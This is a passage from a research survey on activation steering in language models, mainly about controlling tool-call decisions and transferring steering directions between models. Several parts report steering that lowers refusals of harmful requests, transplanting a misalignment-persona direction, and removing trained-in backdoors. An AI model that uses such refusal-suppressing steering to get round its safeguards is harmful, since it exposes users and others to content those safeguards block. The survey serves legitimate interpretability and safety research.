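| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 17.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 0.5% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 2.0% | 45.0% |

Random vectors never changed a text turn to a call. The steering vectors clearly still have an effect in long conversations, but in Qwen3-8B it is much weaker than on coding prompts, where the same vector flipped every decision both ways. The sampling error on the 36.7% is only about 7 points, which is too small to explain the drop.

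A vector can also work poorly on the subject it was built from. Gong and colleagues built the vector for Qwen3.5-4B from telecom conversations in τ²-bench and tested it on telecom conversations, but it produced a tool call on only 7.5% of text turns.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test of tool choice on stored conversations from τ-bench, the benchmark's predecessor. Steering switched 31 to 43% of the calls to a different tool. Both groups examined one decision at a time, so their results don't show what the agent does afterwards. An agent that skips a call may make it on the next turn, and one that calls the wrong tool may notice and correct the mistake.

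### Whole runs

Wu and colleagues also ran five models on 20 airline tasks from start to finish. Whenever a model called a tool, they replaced the tool it named with the one their readout picked from the hidden state. The change in task success ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points across models, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With 20 tasks, a 30-point drop means six fewer successes, so the test is too small to rule out serious harm.

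Wu and colleagues edited the model's output and left the hidden states alone, so this experiment also didn't test steering. Its result depends on whether the readout picks better tools than the model does. There was already reason to doubt that it does, because accuracy had fallen in every model on the Berkeley benchmark when they replaced the model's choice with the readout's in the 10 to 50% of calls where the readout's top two candidates were closest. A steering vector could still work in a live run even if the readout were no help in choosing tools. They say that steering tool choice inside live agent loops remains untested.

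Chen and colleagues have tested steering *whether* a model calls a tool on complete runs. In one study they steered at each heading until the model gave its final answer, and in a later one they steered agents with live web search. But those runs typically involved only a few calls.

For a different behaviour, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B in 1,800 agent runs across 50 scenarios and 36 conditions. A direction for autonomy had the largest effect, shifting the model's behaviour by 1.04 standard deviations at a strength of 3, only slightly more than the 1.01 at a strength of 2.

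### A weaker effect or the wrong strength

A vector that does less in an agent run than in a short prompt may have lost its effect, or it may need a different strength. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, studied this with refusals. Pinto gave models the same harmful requests in two forms, as a plain chat message and inside an agent prompt in the ReAct format, in which the model alternates between written thoughts, tool calls and results. A vector computed from chat prompts made the models refuse less often, and Pinto compared the two effects with a ratio:

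T = (change in the refusal rate in the agent run) / (change in the refusal rate in chat)

T was 1.45 in Qwen2.5-7B at the main strength. In a comparison that combined several strengths where possible, T ranged from 2.00 in Gemma-2-9B to 0.43 in Yi-1.5-9B. The data for three other models were consistent with no change. A strength chosen in chat can therefore be too high or too low for an agent, depending on the model.

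In Qwen2.5-7B, steering worked best at layer 16 in both settings. The added vector also persisted into later layers, where Pinto measured it at 83 to 116% of its chat value across three models. However, steering changed behaviour by different amounts in the two settings.

In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the ReAct format instructions to the prompt accounted for nearly all of the change in T, while real tool results had no measurable effect. The prompt format may therefore have contributed to the τ²-bench results too, although those conversations are far longer than Pinto's agent runs.

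A ratio like T can mislead when one of the two effects is near its limit. When Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B towards refusing harmless requests, the agent refused almost all of them, so the measured ratio of 3.68 is only a lower bound. There is also a more general problem, which an invented example shows. Suppose the share of text turns that become calls at strength α is

r(α) = C · α² / (α² + m²)

Here C is the ceiling, the highest share that any strength can reach, and m is the midpoint, the strength that achieves half of it. Short prompts have C = 100% and m = 0.5. The agent might differ in its midpoint (m = 1) or in its ceiling (C = 62.5%):

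| Strength | Short prompts | Agent, shifted midpoint | Ratio | Agent, lower ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 0.40 | 31% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.63 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 0.85 | 59% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 98% | 94% | 0.96 | 62% | 0.63 |

At a strength of 1, both cases give 50% and a ratio of 0.63, so a researcher has to test several strengths to distinguish them. Doubling the strength brings the agent up to the 80% seen in short prompts if the midpoint has shifted, but no strength reaches 80% if the ceiling is lower.

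In a retitled version of the paper, Pinto fits such curves to the data. A sideways shift describes the difference between chat and agent well in all five combinations of model and behaviour that passed the checks. With the strongest doses excluded, Pinto still counts four of the five as shifts, but the comparison no longer clearly favours a shift in two of the five.

Most results for tool calls come from a single steering strength. One exception is Granite-3.3-8B on requests without an action verb. Subtracting Gong and colleagues' vector stopped 35.5% of these calls at a strength of 1 and 88.5% at 1.5, so 35.5% was not the vector's limit, though a random vector at 1.5 also stopped 27.5%. On τ²-bench they report only a strength of 1, so the 36.7% for Qwen3-8B could be the vector's limit, or the vector might have a larger effect at a higher strength.

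How well a direction works in an agent setting can also depend on what researchers measure. In Qwen3-8B, adding the vector raised the call marker's logit by an average of 19.42 in the τ²-bench conversations and 7.39 on coding prompts, so its effect on the logit was 2.6 times as large in the agent setting. But it turned only 70% of text answers into calls in those conversations, compared with 100% on coding prompts. The most likely explanation is that the marker starts much further behind the leading text token in a real conversation than in a "discuss" prompt.

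Researchers could test steering at Gong and colleagues' decision points, using strengths from 0.5 to 3, random vectors of the same length for comparison, and a check that the calls are well-formed. If suppression in Qwen3-8B rose towards 100% while the random vectors still had little effect, its vector would only need more strength in long conversations. If suppression levelled off near 40%, the decision in those conversations would depend on something the coding vector doesn't capture, and a vector borrowed from another model would be unlikely to do better.

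## Repeating the layer search in other models

To steer a second model, researchers can repeat the whole search in it, using its own hidden states to find a layer and compute a vector, rather than borrow a vector from the first model. Repeating the search shows whether the procedure works beyond the model it was developed on, and whether the layer it finds is at about the same relative depth each time. If it is, later researchers could skip most of the search.

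### The same procedure in seven models

Gong and colleagues repeated their Qwen3-8B experiments in six other models. Each model got its own set of 500 prompt pairs:

| Model | Calls after copying the state | Gap closed by adding | Gap closed by subtracting | Decisions flipped with new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0.97 | 0.71 | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 1.03 | 1.04 | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 0.97 | 0.84 | 100% |
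| Qwen3.5-4B | 99% | 0.84 | 0.61 | 91.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 100% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 100% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 93.5% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 43.0% |

The middle columns show what fraction of the gap in the call marker's logit the vector closes. The last column averages over adding and subtracting the vector on web search, SQL and email prompts.

The procedure worked in every model, but Qwen3-8B, which the researchers studied in most detail, gave the strongest results. Its vector closed more of the gap than any other model's, both when added and when subtracted. In the other six models, subtracting the vector did less than adding it.

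Granite's vector worked much less well on new tools than the other models' vectors did, even after the researchers rescaled it for each tool. It did better in the long customer-service conversations, and it may need a higher strength, as it did on requests without an action verb.

Two findings about how the decision forms also held in all seven models. A probe at the prediction position could distinguish the two kinds of request within the first two layers. Features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed more to the gap than features more active on "write" prompts, though the ratio ranged from 3.3 in Qwen3-4B to 1.3 in Qwen3.5-9B.

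The near-perfect recovery rates are less impressive for the two Qwen3.5 models. In both, Gong and colleagues copied the state entering the last layer (layer 31 of 32, counting from 0). Only that layer could still bring in information from the "discuss" prompt, so the experiment could hardly have failed. They compared neighbouring layers only in Qwen3-8B, so an earlier layer might have worked in the Qwen3.5 models too.

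A vector added that late may also do little more than raise the call marker's score. Wu and colleagues tested this for tool choice in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared their steering direction with an output direction, taken from the model's output weights, that directly raises the score of the intended tool's name. The steering direction switched more calls in the middle layers, but near the last layer the output direction switched at least as many. When they removed the part of the steering direction that lay along the tools' output directions, it still made 92 to 100% of its switches at the middle layer where its advantage had been largest, but almost none at the last layer. The same test on the Qwen3.5 call vectors would show whether they control a decision or only the marker's score.

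### Other families and a mixture-of-experts model

In their study of call rates, Chen and colleagues ran their own procedure on five models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma 4 E4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward block consists of many small networks and a router selects a few of them for each token.

Without steering, tool-call rates ranged from 7% in Qwen3-4B to 83% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. At a steering strength of −2, all five models stopped calling tools. At +2, four of them called a tool on every question, and Qwen3-4B called one on 82%. So the method works on models that rarely call tools and on models that call them too often.

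At high strengths, some of the calls Gemma and gpt-oss wrote were to tools that don't exist. Chen and colleagues count a response as a call if it contains the call marker, so the 100% for these two models probably includes calls that no application could run. Both models also hardly ever chose the Python tool at any strength, and sent most word-sorting and date problems to the search or the calculator. The three Qwen models spread their calls about evenly over the three tools.

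With live web search, steering also raised the other models' accuracy on questions about obscure subjects, from 18–34% to 44–52%. The steered models made 0.75 to 1.2 searches per question.

Wu and colleagues' method for switching between tools also worked in all eight tested models with at least four billion parameters. On a list of 15 invented tools, the models named the intended tool in 56 to 78% of trials, compared with 0 to 1% without steering. The success rate on this list can't exceed 79% because steering can't distinguish between the four tools whose names begin with "get".

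### Older steering methods on up to 36 models

These successes come from a few research groups and from models whose developers trained them to call tools. Other steering methods did worse in a much broader test. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters, from 14 families including Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia and OLMo. Earlier studies had reported good results for all three methods, but on only a handful of models.

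The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the next-word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has risen. On the main TruthfulQA score, it raised Llama 7B from 26% to 32% and Pythia 6.9B from 23% to 26%. Of the eight other models, five scored the same and three scored worse. DoLa relies on right answers becoming more probable relative to wrong ones in the later layers, but in these models the probabilities of both tended to rise sharply at the same layer.

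The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in the prompt. Suppose a prompt shows five words with their opposites and asks for the opposite of a sixth. A task vector is the hidden state from such a prompt, which researchers copy into the model while it processes a prompt without examples. A function vector is built from the average outputs of selected attention heads, and researchers add it to the hidden state. Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks, such as naming opposites, past tenses and capital cities, and searched every layer for the best result. Task vectors reached 90% of the accuracy achieved with five real examples in only 35% of the combinations of model and task. Function vectors did so in 20% with the usual settings, and in 52% when the researchers tuned the strength and the number of heads for each combination.

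A comparison of the models' depth, number of attention heads, vocabulary and other design choices showed no clear pattern that would explain the results. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks.

This doesn't contradict the results on tool calls. Da Silva and colleagues didn't test difference-of-means vectors. A function vector also has to make the model produce one correct word from its entire vocabulary, while a call vector only has to shift a choice between two options, and Gong and colleagues selected prompts on which each model already switched between those options. But the study by Da Silva and colleagues is a good reason not to expect success in an untested model family, and the jump from 20% to 52% shows how much can depend on tuning for each model.

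### Where the search ends up

The depth of the chosen layer varies far more than the success rate. In their study of section headings, Chen and colleagues found that the chosen layers of five models all lay between 45 and 60% of the way through the network, and suggested that representations of tool use settle at a consistent relative depth. The other two studies of the call decision don't support this. The table lists every chosen layer for which the model's total number of layers is known:

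| Model | Study | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small (24B) | Chen, headings | 19 of 40 | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chen, headings | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | Chen, headings | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chen, headings | 45 of 80 | 56% |
| Mistral-Nemo | Chen, headings | 23 of 40 | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B | Chen, call rates | 22 of 36 | 61% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Gong | 25 of 40 | 63% |
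| Qwen3-8B | Gong | 24 of 36 | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B | Gong | 26 of 36 | 72% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Chen, call rates | 35 of 42 | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gong | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Gong | 35 of 40 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gong | 31 of 32 | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Gong | 31 of 32 | 97% |

Chen and colleagues' layers are all shallower than Gong and colleagues', except in Gemma 4. In Mistral-Small, Chen and colleagues used layer 19 and Gong and colleagues used layer 25, although the versions may differ. The two groups also used different releases of Qwen3-4B, where Chen and colleagues added their vector to the output of layer 22 and Gong and colleagues changed the input to layer 26. The output of layer 22 is the input to layer 23, so if both groups count from 0, the edits are three layers apart rather than four.

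### Why the depths differ

The two groups chose their layers by different rules. In the headings study, Chen and colleagues steered against tool calls at each layer and plotted the average number of calls. The curve fell steeply towards the middle of the network and then flattened out, and they chose the layer at the bend. This rule finds roughly the *earliest* layer where steering works well, and the flat stretch after it means that many later layers would have worked about as well. Gong and colleagues looked for a layer where copying the state produced a call on nearly every prompt, and in Qwen3-8B they also wanted complete control in both directions. In that model, adding the vector at layer 22, 61% of the way through the network, already produced calls on 82% of the "discuss" prompts, so the first rule might have led to that layer.

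The token position may matter too. Gong and colleagues intervened at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Chen and colleagues intervened at the "###" that opens each heading, often just after the model has written reasoning that points to the next step. Attention heads could pick up that information in fairly early layers, though nobody has tested this.

The studies also applied and evaluated their interventions differently. Chen and colleagues added a vector at every heading, so it could reduce the average number of calls even if it often failed at individual headings. Gong and colleagues intervened once and counted a success only if the first token changed.

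The studies differ in their models as well as their procedures. The headings study used only Llama and Mistral models, while five of the seven models Gong and colleagues used were Qwen models. Separating the two influences requires applying one procedure to several model families. Chen and colleagues did this in their study of call rates, and the chosen layer was 61% of the way through Qwen3-4B but 83% of the way through Gemma 4 E4B.

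*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also reports differences between model families. It tested whether vectors built from multiple-choice answers push a model towards an answer's meaning or its position in the list. Halfway through the network, meaning mattered more. By 62.5% of the depth, position mattered more in Llama and Mistral, but this change came later in Qwen and Gemma. The same relative depth can therefore be a different stage of the computation in different models.

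It would be too simple to conclude that Qwen models just do everything later. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for steering refusals was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model, but for toxicity the order was reversed, with layers 10, 20 and 21. (The layer for refusals in Qwen means little, because steering there still moved 71% of the examples the wrong way.)

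The most detailed comparison concerns the language a model answers in. For *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) generated about 1.32 million texts with seven Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite models. For each layer, Srivastav found the main directions in which hidden states vary, picked the one that best separated two languages, and steered along it. At some combination of layer and strength, steering could completely switch four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English. But the effective layers differed widely between models.

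The best layers also differed within a single model. In Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23. Steering from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, while steering from Spanish to English worked mostly in the middle layers. To compare directions, Srivastav measured the share of texts in the whole sweep that were in the intended language without heavy repetition. In Qwen3.5-9B, this share was 82.5% when steering from Chinese to English and 6.6% from English to Chinese. A search that tests only one direction, as the headings study did for tool calls, may therefore choose a layer that works poorly in the other.

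Fixed rules of thumb for choosing a layer do badly. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) aimed for about 60% of the depth in every model, but in Llama-3.3-70B it got better results at 41% than at 62.5%. Billa found that steering at the middle layer, a common practice, failed in both OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-2-2B.

The published layers for tool calls range from the middle of the network to the last layer. Researchers can use relative depth to start the search around the halfway point, but not to decide where to stop. Running both selection rules on the same Mistral-Small model, with the same prompts and token position, would show how much of the variation is due to the rules.

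### What to redo for each model

Someone who wants to control tool calls in a new model has to repeat most of the work:

1. **The chat template.** Each family has its own format for listing tools and marking turns. Since the format instructions create much of the tendency to call a tool, prompts in another model's format could change the behaviour under study.
2. **The call marker.** Qwen, Mistral, Granite and Gemma models open a call with different markers. The gpt-oss format has no single opening token, so Chen and colleagues compared the model's preference for the route that leads to a tool with its preference for the route that leads to a direct answer. For models that reason first, they had to bypass the reasoning.
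3. **The prompts.** Verbs that flip the decision in one model may not do so in another, and for Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-Small, Gong and colleagues also replaced the coding tasks with customer-service conversations. Chen and colleagues' ranking of ordinary questions avoids the search for verbs.
4. **The layer.** The search should cover both directions and use different prompts from the final test.
5. **The strength.** A strength that works in one model may be far too weak or too strong in another.
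6. **Quality checks.** These should cover whether the calls are valid and whether the model's other abilities have suffered.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) shortens the layer search by ranking layers by d′, a measure of how clearly the two groups of training states separate, and testing steering only at the top-ranked layers. In one set of tests, the top layer achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement with 5 steered runs instead of 110, and the best of the top three layers matched the full search with 15. The shortcut was least reliable for vectors built from the last token's state, which is how both research groups build theirs for the call decision.

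Strengths are hard to compare because hidden states differ in size between layers and models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of a hidden state at that layer:

η = |α| · |v| / r

Here |v| is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of an unsteered hidden state. If a vector has length 10 and the strength is 2, the push has length 20. That is 40% of a hidden state of length 50, but 5% of one of length 400. Matching η gives a sensible starting point in a new model, though two models can respond differently to pushes of the same relative size.

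Raj's results also show why the quality checks need fresh data. Raj steered seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. In each case, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while appearing to lower scores by at most one percentage point on each of three tests of knowledge and reasoning. On new questions, only 37.5% of these settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the same limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Settings that stayed within the limit could still damage abilities that the three tests didn't cover.

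Checking only for the intended behaviour can miss a complete breakdown. When Srivastav steered Qwen3.5-2B strongly towards Chinese on 200 science questions, every response contained Chinese, but none contained a valid answer. Moderate steering produced Chinese in 98% of responses and lowered accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. Across models, strong steering typically began to cause such failures when applied about three quarters of the way through the network. Four of Gong and colleagues' seven layers are deeper than that. They steered only once, at the end of the prompt, which is much gentler than steering every token, but they scored only the first token, so they could have missed a breakdown later in the response.

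### Models with a trillion parameters

The largest model in these studies of tool-call steering is Llama-3.1-70B. Gong and colleagues tested models of up to 24 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model has 30 billion and uses about three billion of them per token. The largest open-weight models are now far bigger. In October 2026, Mistral published a model about 14 times the size of Llama-3.1-70B, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

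The same search would need much more hardware on a trillion-parameter model. Gong and colleagues say that most of their experiments fit on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need eleven such cards. Models of this size are also usually mixtures of experts, in which a router uses the hidden state to choose which experts process each token. A steering vector can therefore change the choice of experts as well as the input they receive. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that this needn't prevent steering, but they come from a single, much smaller model.

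Results from smaller models show no clear trend to extrapolate. Wu and colleagues' success rate rose with size within the Gemma 3 family, from 31% at one billion parameters to 78% at 27 billion. In the headings study, larger models were harder to steer. Gong and colleagues used an automated search to select 18 to 20 important components in each of four Qwen3 models, then replaced those components' outputs on "write" prompts with their outputs on "discuss" prompts. This removed 98% of the call score in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 83% at 4 billion, 60% at 8 billion and 41% at 14 billion. Larger models may have more alternative routes to a call, although 20 components are also a smaller share of a larger network. If this decline continues, the components found by such searches will account for even less of the call score in very large models, but copying or steering the whole state at one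 position could still work.

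## Carrying a direction from one model into another

Repeating the search in each new model takes new prompts, a new layer sweep and a new vector. Researchers have also tried to translate a direction found in one model (the source) into another (the target).

### Why a vector needs translating

Researchers often can't copy a direction from one model into another because the models' hidden states differ in width. A direction from Qwen3-4B has 2,560 entries, so they can't add it to a hidden state with 4,096. Copying also fails between models of equal width, because each model develops its own coordinates in training.

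The exception is a pair of models that began as the same network. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, moved a direction linked to broad misbehaviour between two versions of Qwen2.5-32B that shared only their pretraining. The direction still had a small effect, with 2.83% of the second model's answers misaligned.

For unrelated models, researchers fit an activation map:

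1. They run the same prompts through both models and save one hidden state per prompt from each, x from the source and y from the target.
2. They look for a matrix M and a constant b that make M · x + b as close as possible to y.
3. They multiply the source's direction v by M and use M · v in the target.

The usual method for step 2 is ridge regression, which minimises

Σ |y(i) − M · x(i) − b|² + λ · |M|²

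where |M|² is the sum of the squared entries of M. As with probes, the penalty on large entries helps to keep M from fitting accidental patterns. The constant b plays no role in step 3. If v is the difference between two average states, b appears in both mapped averages and cancels out.

A probe needs a different rule because it computes a score, w · x, from a source state x, and only y is available in the target. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit a second map in the reverse direction, x ≈ N · y + c. Up to a constant, the score is then w · (N · y) = (Nᵀ · w) · y, so the carried probe has weights Nᵀ · w. Probes kept more of their performance than steering vectors did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but Sadeghi and Becker class nine of the 12 as inconclusive.

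Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used learned maps to carry steering vectors from one model to another for two safety tasks. One task was removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model. Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, steered larger models with vectors from smaller ones in the same family.

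Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted the map without prompts. They used the rows of the two models' output weights for 100,000 tokens, then applied the map to steering vectors from the middle of the network. Vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 could steer the 8B version. The method requires models with the same vocabulary, which in practice means the same family. Being in the same family may not be enough, since the output weights of the different Gemma 2 sizes resembled one another less than those of Llama 3 or GPT-2 did.

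### Three directions and 110 pairs of models

The largest test so far is by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, which makes 110 ordered pairs of source and target. They carried three directions:

- A refusal direction, the average state for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. Adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests.
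- A correctness direction, the average difference between the state after a right answer and the states after wrong ones. Researchers use it to pick the answer to a multiple-choice question whose state lies furthest along it.
- A sentiment probe, which separates positive from negative film reviews.

The carried directions used labels from the source only. Armstrong and colleagues compared each one with the target's own direction through the transfer share:

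transfer share = (E(carried) − E(none)) / (E(own) − E(none))

Here E is the refusal rate on harmless prompts or the share of questions answered correctly. If the target's own direction raises refusals from 2% to 82% and the carried direction raises them to 42%, the transfer share is 50%. The ratio is meaningful only if the target's own direction works, so the comparison excludes targets where it had little effect. This reduced the refusal test to 100 pairs.

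The first map came from 5,400 ordinary questions on nine subjects, including school science, maths and programming. Other maps added unlabeled prompts of the kind the direction deals with, or replaced the ordinary questions altogether:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
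| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

On ARC, a set of school science questions, a negative share means the carried direction picked worse answers than the model's own word probabilities did. For sentiment, the targets' own probes averaged 89.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

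Transferring refusal took very few extra prompts. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the ordinary questions gave 102%. Of 500 runs with different draws, 97% reached at least 80%, and the weakest reached 44%. In one example, a user asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming. The model listed three jobs under a direction carried from Qwen2.5-7B through the first map. When the map included the extra prompts, the model replied that it couldn't help with that information, the same reply it gave under its own direction.

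The 102% comes from one steering strength per target, the lowest at which the target's own direction made the model refuse half of the harmless prompts. Averaged over all strengths, the share was 67% for ordinary questions and 95% with all the task prompts.

Once the map included task prompts, model family and size made no visible difference to how well the refusal direction transferred. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B steered a model seventy times its size with a share of 101%. Size did matter for correctness on ARC, where shares from the two smallest source models ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the target, while every larger source averaged at least 86%. The correctness and sentiment directions also transferred between chat and base models, with shares of 93 to 101% on TruthfulQA and sentiment and 61 to 92% on ARC.

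Armstrong and colleagues take the refusal result as evidence that the models share a mechanism, but the 102% is weaker evidence than it seems. Harmful and harmless instructions produce two groups of states in each model. A map fitted on both groups must send each group's average to its counterpart, so it sends the source's refusal direction to something close to the target's own. This would happen with any two models that separate the groups, however differently they do it. The 54% is more informative because the ordinary questions weren't chosen to contrast harmful requests with harmless ones.

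### How much of a direction the map covers

A short derivation shows why the prompts matter so much. Suppose the two models correspond perfectly, so that y = A · x + b for some matrix A. The target's own direction is then A · v. Let C be the scatter matrix of the source states, which records how much they vary in each direction:

C = Σ (x(i) − x̄) · (x(i) − x̄)ᵀ

Ridge regression doesn't return A itself. It returns

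M = A · S, with S = C · (C + λI)⁻¹

so the carried direction is A · (S · v). The matrix S shrinks v before A translates it. If the states have a scatter of s along one of their main axes, S multiplies that component of v by s / (s + λ). The factor is close to 1 where the prompts vary a lot and 0 where they don't vary at all. Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score as the share of the vector's length that is left:

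c = |S · v| / |v|

It takes a value between 0 and 1, and computing it requires no labels from the target.

Suppose hidden states have two numbers, and the target stores the same two numbers in reverse order. The source's direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the target's own is (0.8, 0.6). If the prompts vary only along the first axis, and vary a lot, S keeps the 0.6 and deletes the 0.8:

S · v = (0.6, 0), so c = 0.6

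The map turns this into (0, 0.6), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1. That is 53° away from the target's own direction, so only 0.6 of each push is along that direction. The map contains no information about where the target stores the second number, because that number never changed in the training data.

Now add a few prompts that vary along the second axis, enough for a scatter of 9λ. The factor for that axis rises from 0 to 0.9:

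S · v = (0.6, 0.72), so c = 0.94

The carried direction is (0.72, 0.6), only 3° off. A small number of relevant prompts can therefore correct most of the error, as 16 prompts per class did for refusal.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a general limit that also allows for random noise in the target's states. If θ is the angle between the target's own direction and the average carried one, then

sin θ ≤ κ · √(1 − c²), with κ = |A| · |v| / |A · v|

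where |A| is the most that A stretches any vector. In the example A only swaps two numbers, so κ is 1. The limit is then 0.8 in the first case, which is exactly the sine of 53°. If A stretches v much less than other vectors, κ is large and the limit says little.

Across more than 16,000 runs, Armstrong and colleagues found a rank correlation between coverage and transfer of about 0.7 for refusal and for both correctness tests, but only 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with a coverage score of at least 0.95 had an average transfer share of 99%, compared with 4% for those below 0.8.

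The score has to be judged separately for each direction, because an average score of 0.88 went with a share of 54% for refusal, while 0.83 went with 88% on ARC. The score also does not help in choosing between models. With the map from ordinary questions, its correlation with transfer across the refusal pairs was −0.05, although the average share ranged from 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81% with Gemma 2 2B. Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from differences between good and bad sets of prompts.

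A map can transfer a direction poorly even when its training data covers the right topic. The map fitted on ordinary questions carried over only 16% of the correctness gain on ARC, although 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction acts on the state after a question and a proposed answer, and those 600 prompts contained no answers. By the same logic, a map for the call decision would need prompts with tool descriptions and a call template, which ordinary questions lack.

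### Which failures low coverage explains

Low coverage is a good explanation for why maps fail on new subjects, a problem Armstrong and colleagues had reported earlier. Their maps fitted on one subject had an R² of 0.48 on new questions about that subject and −1.94 on the other subjects. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average state and negative for anything worse.) A map fitted on all nine subjects reached 0.47, so the models did correspond across subjects, but the single-subject maps had no data from the other subjects.

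In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Gemma 2 2B's own steering direction succeeded in 31% of cases for Bulgarian and English, while one carried over from Gemma 2 9B succeeded in 1%. For Czech and English, the figures were 42% and 2%. Directions for languages that are common in web text carried over better. Low coverage may also explain this difference, if the prompts used to build the map contained little Bulgarian or Czech.

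In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code and computed a difference-of-means direction at each model's last layer. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced "code spillover" (roughly, code in answers where it doesn't belong) by 21 to 51 points, while random directions did almost nothing. Directions carried from another family through a ridge map reduced it by 13 to 46 points, but in this test random directions of the same size did about as well.

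A poorly covered direction could easily end up no better than a random one. But low coverage doesn't explain why random directions started to have a large effect in the tests between models. Perhaps the pushes in those tests were stronger, and any push of that size disrupted the behaviour. The last layer is also a poor place for a map. In Armstrong and colleagues' models, the R² of maps fitted on all nine subjects fell from 0.47 halfway through the network to 0.34 at the end.

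Model size is another possible cause of failure. *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (Agarwal, 2026) found that steering between architectures works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest targets, with 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters, reached refusal shares of 97% and 102%, so small size alone doesn't prevent transfer.

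Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, notes that Agarwal scored steering by a win rate at a chosen strength. A win rate reveals little about transfer unless the target models' own vectors clearly work. In an invented example, a baseline wins 65% of comparisons, the targets' own vectors win 68%, and carried vectors win 70%. The transfer share would be (70 − 65) / (68 − 65) = 167%, which is meaningless, and better coverage couldn't help because there is so little effect to carry over. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the target's own refusal direction to raise refusals by at least 30 points.

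Wu and colleagues' directions for choosing a tool failed to transfer between model families. Low coverage is a possible reason, but their study predates the coverage score. The tool's name is also a problem, because near the end of the network their steering direction mostly raised the score of a particular name, which models from different families may split into different tokens.

### Matching layers between models

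An activation map connects a layer of one model to a layer of another. Most researchers pair layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 24 of a 36-layer model with layer 21 of a 32-layer model.

Armstrong and colleagues' measurements show how this can go wrong. Before carrying anything, they tried each model's own refusal direction at three depths and recorded the highest rate of refusals on harmless prompts at any strength:

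| Model | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Half depth worked in nine of the ten target models, but not in Qwen2.5-72B, where the depth was changed to 75%. Using either depth for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B would have given a direction that failed in one of them.

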